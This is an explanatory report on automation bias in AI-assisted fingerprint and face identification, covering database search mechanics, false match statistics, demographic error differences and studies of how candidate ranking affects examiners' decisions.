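# Automation bias in AI-assisted forensic identification: how false fingerprint and face matches become arrests, and what verification can prevent

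## How a database search works and where human judgement enters

Police forces and laboratories search databases to find the source of an unknown fingerprint or face. Software compares the unknown image, called the probe, with a gallery of known people's images and returns a ranked list of the records that resemble it most. A person then decides whether any of those records comes from the same finger or shows the same face. Automation bias is that person's tendency to rely on the software's output instead of examining the evidence themselves. If the top record belongs to an innocent person with a similar print or face, an examiner who relies on the ranking may report a match, and a detective who relies on that report may make an arrest.

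### From card files to national galleries

Automation began with fingerprints, because the card files had become too large for clerks to keep up with searches. By the early 1960s the FBI's criminal file covered about 15 million people, and staff could classify and search only 3.3 incoming cards per employee per hour, according to Moses, Higgins and colleagues in *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)*. In 1963 the FBI turned to engineers at the US standards agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They studied how technicians compared prints by eye and proposed that a computer compare minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, in much the same way. The first production readers reached the FBI in 1975 and 1976. This work led to the automated fingerprint identification system, or AFIS, which is software that searches a print against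 a gallery and returns a ranked set of similar records.

The FBI had wanted automation mainly to identify people from full sets of ten prints. San Francisco installed a system in December 1983, after voters approved it by ballot. It served a new crime scene unit and concentrated on latent prints, the partial or smudged fingerprints that people leave by chance on surfaces. Identifications from latent prints rose tenfold in 1984, and other cities and states followed. Moses and colleagues report that a directory of users listed 500 sites worldwide by 1999. The FBI's national system became fully operational in July of that year.

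Police face search came later. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, launched its system in 2001, and by 2016 police were searching Florida's database about 8,000 times a month, according to *Florida & Pinellas County Sheriff's Office (PCSO)* (2016), part of The Perpetual Line-Up, a Georgetown Law study of police face recognition. The FBI began a pilot for state police in December 2011 and opened the full service in April 2015, according to *Face Recognition Technology* (2016) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

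The galleries are now very large. In 2026 the FBI asked suppliers for matching software that could handle more than a billion biometric records of all types, according to FedScoop's *FBI looks to beef up its biometric matching capabilities*. Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization* reports that the same request lists 200 million fingerprint records with more than 5.2 million searches a month, a latent repository of 650 million records with 24,800 searches, and 175 million face records with 4,800. Most searches are therefore routine, and only a tiny share look for the source of a crime scene print or a surveillance image.

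The FBI's figure for faces also understates police use, since Florida alone was running more searches a decade earlier. Local practice varies. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that Detroit's police have cut their searches under stricter rules and can use the state police's software. Virginia law requires local and campus police chiefs to publish figures on their face searches every year, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services analysed them in *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025).

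### One print and one face through a search

Suppose a burglar touches a window frame and a camera across the street films the burglar's face. A technician recovers a latent print from the window frame, an investigator takes a still from the video, and each image becomes a probe for a database search.

The software first reduces the probe to a template, a compact numerical description that it can compare quickly with others. For a fingerprint, the template mainly records the position and direction of the minutiae. In 1966 the FBI specified that its first reader should record positions in units no larger than a tenth of a millimetre and directions in steps of no more than 11.25 degrees. For a face, the software extracts features to create a template that GAO calls a faceprint.

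Human judgement enters before the search begins. An operator normally reviews the minutiae of a latent print one by one, and Moses and colleagues note that the result depends partly on the operator's experience. Searching again with a second operator, or with a second marking of the same print, can find a record that the first search missed. For a face search, somebody has to choose the frame, and the available frames may be poor because surveillance images are often degraded (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, *Peepers & Pixels*, 2025).

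Next the software compares the probe's template with those in the gallery and gives each comparison a similarity score, which measures how alike the two images are. A score of 95 does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that they show the same person. Each company uses its own proprietary method to extract and compare features, so the same score may mean different things in different products.

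The software ranks gallery records by score and returns those most similar to the probe as a candidate list. An agency can set a threshold, a score above which the system reports a match or returns a candidate, or it can request a fixed number of candidates. With a threshold, the list may come back empty. The FBI's face system, as GAO described it in 2016, let police request between 2 and 50 photographs, with 20 as the default, and always filled the list even if none was a close match. Michigan officials told GAO that they always requested 50, because with a poor probe the right person may fall outside the top 10 or 20.

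NIST (2019) tests face recognition software both with the threshold at zero, which it calls "investigation", and with a higher threshold, which it calls "identification". A high threshold lets the software work without a human reviewer, which practitioners call "lights-out" operation, but it also discards true matches with weak scores. NIST found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came first but with a score so low that true and false matches were indistinguishable, so a person has to review the results.

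How much human review a search needs depends on the type of print. Comparisons between two full sets of ten prints run with little or no human intervention, but an examiner must carefully review the candidates for a latent print, according to Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017) in *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, an assessment for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They stress that developers design latent AFIS to find the most similar prints in a gallery, not to determine whether a given record came from the same finger as the probe or how strongly the resemblance supports that conclusion.

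Fingerprint examiners make that decision using a procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). The examiner studies the latent print to judge what detail it holds, compares it with the candidate's print, and then decides whether the two share a source, come from different sources or allow no conclusion. A second examiner then checks the result. The value of this check depends heavily on whether the second examiner knows the first conclusion or works without knowing it, which is called blind verification.

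The people who judge faces vary more in their training. A facial reviewer checks candidate lists, often with little training, while a facial examiner is trained to make detailed forensic comparisons. New York's police assign the candidates to specially trained investigators, according to NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026). State and local police who search the FBI's gallery receive the ranked list and must do the human analysis themselves. FBI agents instead send the probe to an internal unit, which had 29 trained specialists when GAO examined it and returned at most one or two photographs. An agent who receives a single photograph learns much less about how many other people resembled the probe than an officer who sees the ranked list.

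### Verification, identification and the status of a lead

Biometric engineers distinguish two tasks that the public often confuses. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the software tests the claim, as when a camera at an airport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. (The "V" in ACE-V also stands for verification, but in a different sense.) In one-to-many identification, no one claims an identity, and the software compares the probe with the whole gallery.

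A low error rate in one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller's face with an identity document, does not imply a low error rate in a database search. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. It measures the risk in a single comparison, and a search repeats that risk across millions of records. A large gallery is therefore likely to contain a close non-match, a record from a different person that closely resembles the probe. Officials at the gate can also check the traveller's document and claimed identity by other means, whereas the person whose photograph comes back from a police search has usually done nothing to prompt the comparison.

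For this reason, US policy treats a face search result as an investigative lead, which justifies further inquiry but does not by itself identify anyone. In its best practices for law enforcement, the Department of Justice tells agencies not to use face search candidates as the sole basis for identification or for probable cause, the level of justification US law requires for an arrest or a search warrant. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* reports that the FBI's policy for its own face system has the same limit.

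The burglary detective therefore receives two results of different standing. The fingerprint examiner's conclusion, unlike the AFIS ranking that led to it, is an expert opinion about identity that a prosecutor can offer as evidence. The face result is only an investigative lead. To build a case from it, the detective needs evidence of identity that does not derive from the resemblance the software found, such as location, bank or travel records. A photo array, in which a witness tries to pick the offender from a set of photographs, is a doubtful substitute because the suspect was included for resembling the offender, and the witness may be responding to the same resemblance.

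### The origin of automation bias

The idea that people over-rely on such systems comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA on cockpits in which computers had taken over tasks such as navigation and fault detection. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The aids are generally accurate, so this heuristic, or mental short cut, is often sensible and therefore hard to give up. In *Automation*, Skitka extended the concern to nuclear power plants and medical diagnosis, warning that aids meant to reduce human error might create new kinds of it.

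Skitka separates two such errors. In one, the error of commission, people follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or in spite of information that contradicts it. A fingerprint examiner would make this error by accepting the top candidate after a cursory look, or by seeing a discrepancy between the prints and explaining it away. Skitka set out to test whether people stop looking once the machine has given an answer, as in the first example, or look but discount what they find, as in the second. The difference matters for prevention because a rule requiring examiners to record more detail would help with the first failing, but might do little for an examiner who has the detail and gives it too little weight.

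An error of omission occurs when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. AFIS searches can cause this error too. Moses and colleagues put the chance that a latent print search finds its mate at about 70 to 80 per cent, based on the acceptance tests that agencies commonly write into contracts. They warn that a failed search does not mean that the person is absent from the gallery. An examiner who assumes it does can miss the true source. A failed search can also lead to an error of commission, because the best candidate on the list is then somebody else.

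Complacency, a concept related to automation bias, comes from research on process control and other monitoring work. It describes operators failing to watch an automated system closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias fits forensic work better because examiners judge a recommendation rather than supervise a running process, though a heavy caseload could plausibly encourage both.

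Contextual bias occurs when a comparison is influenced by case information that has no bearing on whether the two images match, such as news that the suspect has confessed. Thompson and colleagues emphasise that it operates without conscious awareness and implies no misconduct. Automation bias comes from the software's own output, which does concern the resemblance between the images but which the examiner is supposed to test. Both biases can arise from the same screen, because many face search systems show each candidate's similarity score next to biographical details such as previous trouble with the law, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). Hiding only the score or only the criminal record would leave the other in view.

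### Where a false positive can arise

A false positive occurs when the software returns, or someone accepts, an innocent person as the source of the probe. The term covers errors at different stages, so it helps to specify whether the software or a person made the error.

The software produces a false positive whenever it returns a record from the wrong person. This is unavoidable when the list has a fixed length. If the gallery holds one photograph of each person, at least 19 people on a list of 20 are not the person in the probe, even when the system works as designed. The examiner makes a false positive by accepting one of those people as the source. Investigators make one by treating a lead as an identification, which they can do even when the examiner reported only a possible candidate. Careful investigators can also catch an examiner's error, for instance by finding travel records that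 place the suspect in another city.

Before the FBI deployed its face recognition system, it tested how often a list of 50 candidates included the right person. The Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the FBI had not assessed how often errors occurred or tested the shorter lists that police sometimes requested, including the default list of 20.

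## Why a large search returns convincing wrong candidates

A short calculation shows how strongly the number of innocent people a search returns depends on the size of the gallery and the false match rate.

### The arithmetic of a large gallery

If a gallery has N records and the false match rate is f, the software returns an average of N × f false positives per search. Assuming the comparisons are independent, the chance that it returns at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N, because (1 − f)^N is the chance that all N comparisons with innocent people stay below the threshold.

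Suppose a gallery holds 10 million people and the software has a false match rate of 1 in a million. Software can achieve that rate on good photographs. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, put the share of true pairs that modern systems miss below 1 per cent at a false match rate below 1 in a million. The search returns 10 false positives on average, and the chance of at least one exceeds 99.99 per cent. If the offender has a 50 per cent chance of being in the gallery, and the software has a 95 per cent chance of finding an offender who is there, the expected number of true matches is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. Over many such searches, only about 4.5 per cent of candidates (0.475 of every 10.475) are the offender.

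A false match rate of 1 in 100 million changes the result completely, as the second row below shows.

| False match rate | Chance offender is in gallery | Expected false positives | Expected true matches | Share of candidates who are the offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 10 | 0.475 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 50% | 0.1 | 0.475 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 0.1 | 0.095 | 49% |

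The second and third rows are for the same software and differ only in the chance that the offender is in the gallery, which police rarely know. A first-time offender, or one from another state, may have no record in the gallery.

These shares are averages over all the candidates from many searches. The number of candidates a particular search returns also helps in judging its result. Under the assumptions of the second row, when a search returns exactly one candidate, that candidate is the offender about 90 per cent of the time, because a false positive can appear alone only if the offender is not in the database or the software has missed them.

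The table keeps the chance of finding the offender at 95 per cent throughout, but in real searches a stricter threshold also rejects more true matches. If the move to 1 in 100 million cut that chance to 60 per cent, the share of correct candidates in the second row would fall from 83 to 75 per cent. Poor images worsen this trade-off, because a blurred still can lower the offender's score while leaving some innocent person's score high.

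A search will return more false positives than the average false match rate predicts if the gallery holds many people of the offender's age, sex and ethnicity. The average is taken over many pairs of people, and may include pairs that nobody would confuse, such as a teenage girl and an elderly man. The rate is much higher between people who share those three traits, or between siblings.

### What a similarity score leaves out

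The phrase "93% match" comes from the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man. His lawyers allege in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that police treated a face search result as a near-certain identification. The software company chooses the scale for any similarity score, including this percentage. The ACLU notes that some products use percentages and others use a number from 0 to 1,000. A company could relabel its scale from 0 to 1,000 as 0 to 100 per cent without changing the strength of the evidence.

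The score also depends only on the two images, so a pair of photographs would get the same score whether the gallery held a thousand people or 10 million, and whether or not the suspect was in another city that day. The probability that the photographs show the same person depends on these and other facts of the case.

A likelihood ratio is one step in converting a score into a probability. It divides the chance of seeing such a score if the images show the same person by the chance of seeing it if they show different people. In an invented example, a score of about 93 turns up in 2 per cent of same-person comparisons and in 1 in 10 million different-person comparisons. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 divided by 0.0000001, or 200,000, which means the score is 200,000 times more likely if the candidate is the offender than if the candidate is someone else.

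A candidate with a likelihood ratio of 200,000 can still be unlikely to be the offender, because the ratio has to be combined with the odds before the search. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the offender is among 10 million people, each of them starts with a chance of 1 in 20 million. Multiplying those odds by 200,000 gives odds of about 1 to 100, or a probability of roughly 1 per cent that the candidate is the offender. Even odds would require a ratio of 20 million. Evidence from outside the search, such as bank records that place the candidate near the scene, can raise the odds the rest of the way.

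To calculate an accurate ratio, a laboratory would need scores from images like those in the case. Scores from passport photographs would overstate the strength of a match to a frame from a shop camera. The laboratory would also need to account for how the search selects candidates. The top candidate has the highest score among millions, so the laboratory should compare that score with the highest score a wrong candidate usually gets in a gallery of that size, rather than with the score of a randomly chosen stranger.

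### The dispute over DNA database hits

Statisticians argued over the same problem when police began to search DNA databases. In 2004, a search of California's database of about 338,000 offenders' profiles linked John Puckett to the 1972 murder of a San Francisco nurse. The sample had deteriorated and yielded only a partial profile, which would match about 1 in 1.1 million unrelated people. The jury in *People v. Puckett* heard that figure and convicted him in 2008. It did not hear that the chance of a coincidental match somewhere in the database was about 1 in 3.

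The second figure is the match probability multiplied by the number of profiles searched, as the US National Research Council recommended in 1996. Here 338,000 divided by 1.1 million is about 0.31. As with N × f in the face search, this is the number of coincidental matches to expect if the murderer is not in the database. Supporters of the correction argue that 1 in 1.1 million describes a test of one person whom police already suspected, whereas California's search checked 338,000 profiles, any of which could have matched by coincidence.

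The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly took the opposite view in 1996, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. They pointed out that a search that finds one match also excludes everyone else in the database, and each exclusion removes a possible alternative source. A database hit is therefore slightly stronger evidence than the same match to a person tested alone. If a database held everyone on Earth and only one person matched, the match would identify the source, yet the council's correction would treat it as weaker evidence than a hit in a small database.

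To compare the two positions, suppose that 2 million people, including everyone in the database, could equally well have left the sample. If police had tested only Puckett and found a match, the probability that he was the source would be about 35 per cent, since nearly two others among the 2 million should match by chance. Once the search has excluded the rest of the database, about 1.66 million untested people remain, about 1.5 of whom should match by chance. The probability rises to 1 in 2.5, or 40 per cent.

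The corrected figure gives the same result if it is used consistently. In 1999 the statistician Anders Stockmarr defended it as the answer to a different question, whether the source is anywhere in the database. The likelihood ratio for that question is only about 3.3, the inverse of 0.31, but the starting odds are much better because 338,000 of the 2 million people are in the database. Combining the two gives the same 40 per cent chance. The mathematical dispute is therefore mostly about which question to put to a jury. Jurors may mistake "1 in 1.1 million" for the chance that the defendant is innocent, when on these assumptions the DNA alone leaves a 60 per cent chance that somebody else was the source. California's Supreme Court nonetheless held in *People v. Nelson*, also in 2008, that prosecutors may present the uncorrected figure after a database hit.

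The starting odds matter as much for faces and fingerprints as they do for DNA, but exclusions are less reassuring. A clear difference between two good DNA profiles rules a person out, but a low face-match score may mean only that the offender turned away from the camera, and a latent print search can miss the right finger. Laboratories can also estimate the match probability for DNA from how common each genetic marker is in the population, but they have no equally settled method for a smudged print or a face in a blurred still.

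A DNA laboratory can sometimes test markers that the search did not use, which gives new evidence about the candidate. The nearest equivalent for faces is to compare details that the software may ignore, such as the marks, scars and tattoos that Edakoth and colleagues mention. A detective who agrees that the two faces look alike adds much less evidence, because the search chose the candidate for that likeness.

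### Why better software leaves harder errors

Weak face software makes mistakes that a person can easily see, such as matching two strangers because similar shadows fall across their faces. As developers remove those mistakes, the remaining false positives increasingly involve people who look alike. Better software also lets an agency set a stricter threshold without losing many true matches, and the only wrong candidates who pass that threshold are the closest lookalikes.

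Edakoth and colleagues show how strong this filter is. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost 9 million comparisons between different people. A threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 9,000 of those pairs, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass about 90. Those 90 are the pairs the algorithms scored as most similar. Untrained reviewers accepted pairs from the strictest range as matches more than twice as often as pairs from the most lenient range.

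The stricter setting still lets far fewer errors past reviewers in total, because it cuts the number of false pairs a hundredfold while only doubling the rate at which reviewers accept them. But because that rate rises, an agency cannot use a reviewer's success with older software, or at a looser setting, to predict how well that reviewer will catch the errors that remain. The study's gallery was also far smaller than those police use, and the researchers expect larger galleries to contain even closer resemblances.

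If an agency applies no threshold, a search returns a full list of candidates even when the offender is not in the gallery. Better software can make that list more misleading because it picks the people who look most like the offender.

### What NIST's rankings measure

NIST continually tests one-to-many face software that companies submit. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that in the August 2026 results it ranked first in every type of mugshot search, including one against 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors on a border test by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. Singal (2026) described narrowing gaps between companies in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, so first place now means less than it once did. By September, a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, had climbed the rankings, according to Singal's (2026)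 *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*.

The leading algorithms already had small error rates in earlier rounds of NIST's tests. In 2023 Idemia's software correctly matched 99.88 per cent of faces in the 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In 2024 NEC's software missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

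Percentages like these describe searches for people who are in the gallery. They do not measure how often the software returns somebody when the offender is absent, which is when an innocent person ends up at the top of the list. Mugshots are also taken from the front in good light, unlike most images from crime scenes.

The same caution applies to fingerprints. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that Idemia's software missed 0.03 per cent of people in a NIST search of 1.6 million index finger images, and that at most 0.1 per cent of searches for people not in the database returned anyone. Those were recorded prints taken under controlled conditions. Latent prints are far harder to match, and the figures from Moses and colleagues show that latent searches miss the right record much more often.

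### False positives by race, sex and age

NIST's first large study of demographic differences, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), found that false match rates in one-to-one comparisons often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, though some one-to-many algorithms showed little difference. Companies have long since replaced the software it tested, but *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) found the disparities still present in NIST's one-to-one results of September 2026.

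The most detailed recent evidence on police searches comes from Britain. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police forces run around 25,000 face searches on it a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the database's software, which is made by Cognitec. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL researchers searched for 401 volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

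With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the searches for people who were in the database. The table shows the share of searches for people who were not in the database that returned at least one wrong candidate at each threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found when present | Wrong candidate returned, all | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
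|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Asian volunteers was 4.0 per cent. Searches for people aged 21 to 29 returned a wrong candidate 5.2 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over. The rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the test included only 60 Black women and the white women's rate was so close to zero that a few more errors would have changed the ratio greatly. The finding that Black women had a higher rate than white women is much more reliable, since Black women had the highest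 rate at every threshold that produced false positives.

A search puts people in the gallery at risk of false suspicion. The National Physical Laboratory found that wrong candidates mostly belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so a search for an unknown Black woman mainly exposes other Black women. Each group's share of wrong candidates also depends on whom police search for. When the researchers weighted the probes to match arrests and set the threshold at 0.70, white men made up 29 per cent of the top wrong candidates and Black women 9 per cent, although in the arrest figures they used, white men accounted for about 69 per cent of arrests and Black women about 1 per cent. The gap would probably be narrower in a real custody gallery, which would have a smaller proportion of Black women than the test gallery.

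Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Idemia algorithm that the Home Office chose as a replacement did far better on the same volunteers. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong candidate was 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found every person who was present and returned nobody when the person was absent, whatever their race, sex or age. At a much lower threshold, chosen so that 5 per cent of searches for absent people returned someone overall, this false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, though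 only the differences by age were statistically significant.

The results of an older test of NEC's software for two British police forces, now also out of date, likewise depended on the setting. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reports no demographic variation for searches of stored images. However, Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that false positives increased at lower thresholds and affected Black subjects more often.

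Idemia's clean result may not hold in police use. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the researchers excluded comparisons between a pair of identical twins from the false positive figures because the twins scored as high as true matches usually do. The gallery was also about a hundredth the size of the national database.

Database size alone could greatly increase the number of false matches. For the Cognitec software, the 2.7 per cent rate at a threshold of 0.80 implies a false match rate of about 1 in 6.6 million per record. On 19 million records, the formula predicts nearly three false positives per search and a 94 per cent chance of at least one. This extrapolation is crude because it assumes independent comparisons and the test's balanced mix of people. Police figures suggest that the 94 per cent estimate is too high for the threshold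 in use at the time. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that 56 per cent of searches produced any potential match, right or wrong. The Home Office and police chiefs would not disclose the current threshold.

Police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce the bias, and the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Wilding and Boffey found that forces complained of losing investigative leads, and that the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The lost leads must have included some offenders, since even on the NPL's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7 per cent of true matches. But the drop to 14 per cent does not show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, which forces would need to know to judge how much the stricter threshold had harmed their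 investigations.

The Home Office relies on people to catch the software's errors at the looser setting. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must assess every potential match by eye. The police reissued their training and guidance on these checks after the NPL's findings. The NPL tested only the software and did not measure how many wrong candidates the checks remove.

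## How the ranking of candidates affects fingerprint examiners

An examiner who opens an AFIS candidate list can see which print the software ranked first before looking at any ridge detail. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether knowing this changes examiners' conclusions. The US Department of Justice funded the project, and Dror and Wertheim published it in a journal in 2012 with Peter Fraser-Mackenzie and Walajtys.

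### A test hidden in casework

The 23 examiners in the first experiment all did casework in forensic laboratories and were qualified to testify as experts. They received the lists through the software they used for remote work and did not know they were taking part in a study.

Dror and Wertheim chose 160 latent prints of medium and low quality whose true source they knew, and searched them against the fingerprint records of just over 3,000 people. Half the prints got a list of 10 candidates and half a list of 20. They then made five versions of each list. One left out the true match, and the others put it first, near the top (second or third), low down (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners received different versions, so the researchers could compare decisions on the same pair of prints at different ranks.

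Each examiner worked through 160 lists, which gave 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons in all. About half the lists contained the true match. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, even after finding a match.

Examiners missed 27.4 per cent of the 1,832 true matches, either by concluding that the prints came from different fingers (false exclusions) or by reaching no conclusion (false inconclusives). The table shows both types of error by the position of the true match in the candidate list.

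| Error on the true match | First | Near the top | Low down | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False inconclusive, list of 10 | 10.5% | 13.8% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| False exclusion, list of 10 | 15.3% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| False inconclusive, list of 20 | 13.6% | 10.5% | 16.5% | 12.5% |
| False exclusion, list of 20 | 13.0% | 15.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| All misses, both lists | 26.2% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 26.3% |

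The differences between positions were not statistically significant, and examiners missed the match almost exactly as often when it came last as when it came first. But the experiment had only about 458 true matches at each position, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference of a few percentage points.

Rank had a clearer effect on how long examiners spent on a comparison. They spent significantly longer on the true match when it came first than when the same print appeared anywhere else in the list. They also spent longer on each true match in a list of 10 than in a list of 20. Examiners missed more matches when they compared prints quickly, and this link was stronger when the match ranked below first. Dror and Wertheim infer that a low rank leads examiners to hurry and so to miss matches.

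The second half of that inference is weaker than the first because the researchers controlled the rank but not how long examiners looked. Examiners may have decided quickly for other reasons, such as a latent print with little usable detail. Misses also did not rise steadily down the list, as they should have if low ranks caused many misses by making examiners hurry.

### Wrong identifications near the top of the list

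The examiners also made 49 false identifications (0.09 per cent of all comparisons), which clustered at the first and second positions. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a false identification fell by about 35 per cent with each step down a list of 10 candidates, and by about 42 per cent with each step down a list of 20.

Some clustering of false identifications near the top of the list would occur even if examiners ignored the rank, because the software puts the closest non-matches there. Dror and Wertheim therefore looked at the lists that contained the true match. They argue that if similarity alone explained the clustering, examiners should not accept a wrong print when a better one was lower on the same list. But on the lists of 20, examiners made four such errors, each time accepting the first or second print when the true match was further down.

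These four errors may have been accidental clicks. Of the 49 false identifications, 37 came from lists on which the examiner had recorded more than one identification, although at most one could be correct. Examiners told the researchers that stray or repeated clicks were probably the cause. Excluding those lists leaves 12 false identifications, which still cluster near the top. However, none of the 12 come from the lists of 20, and the pattern on the remaining lists that held the true match is no longer statistically significant. Dror and Wertheim report the results with and without the excluded lists because an expectation about where the match will be could itself cause carelessness. An examiner can also make two unrelated mistakes on one list, by accepting a close non-match and then failing to recognise the true match.

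The second experiment offers a better test, because the researchers shuffled some lists so that rank and score were unrelated to similarity. Examiners made 31 false identifications in another 55,200 comparisons, again mostly near the top of the list. On lists of 10, the odds of a false identification were about 3.4 times as high when the list had been shuffled, as would be expected if examiners accepted some prints because of their rank. But lists of 20 showed no such increase, and 31 errors were too few for the researchers to check whether errors still clustered near the top on the shuffled lists alone.

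Dror and Wertheim also tested the similarity scores separately from the order. In the second and third experiments they widened the spread of scores on some lists, so that the highest scores rose and the lowest fell. The change had no significant overall effect on misses in either experiment. The third experiment fits poorly with their conclusion that rank influences examiners more than scores do, because examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores, while the position of the true match made no significant difference to their time.

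### Why measured error rates run from 0.1 to 28 per cent

Dror and Wertheim warn against using their figures as error rates because a gallery of 3,000 people contains few close non-matches. Other researchers have measured how often examiners match a print to the wrong person, with very different results.

After the FBI misidentified Brandon Mayfield in the 2004 Madrid bombing case, an FBI committee called for tests of examiners' accuracy. In the best-known study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. For the non-matching pairs, they chose difficult results from searches of an FBI database of 58 million people. Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a rate of 0.1 per cent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of true matches, and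 85 per cent of examiners made that error at least once.

By 2021 the FBI's gallery had grown to about 128 million people. The draft instructions for a new test, Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), warned that the larger gallery could return closer non-matches. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 156 examiners, who each received 80 non-matching and 20 matching pairs. They made false identifications in 0.2 per cent of responses to non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2 per cent of true matches. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger gallery had raised the rate of false identifications, and suggest that laboratories' precautions may be working.

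*Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020; published in full in 2021) reported far higher error rates from a mandatory proficiency test of 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. The test included two close non-matches, in which examiners saw eight minutiae that corresponded, followed by one that did not.

| Study | Non-matching pairs | False identifications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
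| Ulery and colleagues | 224 | 6 of 4,083 | 0.1% |
| Hicklin and colleagues | 151 | reported only as a rate, of 11,394 responses | 0.2% |
| Koehler and Liu, first pair | 1 | 17 of 107 | 15.9% |
| Koehler and Liu, second pair | 1 | 27 of 96 | 28.1% |

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of pairs. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports 11,394 responses to 151 non-matching pairs in the 2022 American test, or about 75 responses per pair. If one of those pairs had been as deceptive as the easier of the two Chinese pairs, around a dozen examiners should have accepted it as a match. But Hicklin and colleagues found no pair that more than one examiner had wrongly identified. So the American test either contained no pair of that difficulty, or its conditions made such pairs much less likely to mislead examiners. It therefore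 cannot show how examiners would perform when a search returns such a pair, and none of these studies shows how often that happens in casework.

One important difference was that the Chinese instructions discouraged examiners from answering "inconclusive", as Chinese casework does. The American examiners could use that answer freely and gave it for 12.9 per cent of non-matching pairs. If they had called one in 20 of those inconclusive pairs a match instead, their false identification rate would have risen from 0.2 to about 0.8 per cent.

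Error rates also depend on whether researchers count inconclusive answers. The 0.2 per cent is a share of all answers, including inconclusive ones and latent prints that the examiner judged too poor to compare. Counting only definite conclusions raises it to about 0.3 per cent. The choice matters much more for missed matches. Hicklin and colleagues' examiners wrongly excluded 4.2 per cent of true matches, but they called another 17.5 per cent inconclusive and rejected 15.8 per cent as having no value. Dror and Wertheim's 27.4 per cent counts false inconclusives as misses, so it is fairer to compare the 4.2 per cent with their false exclusions alone, which averaged about 15 per cent.

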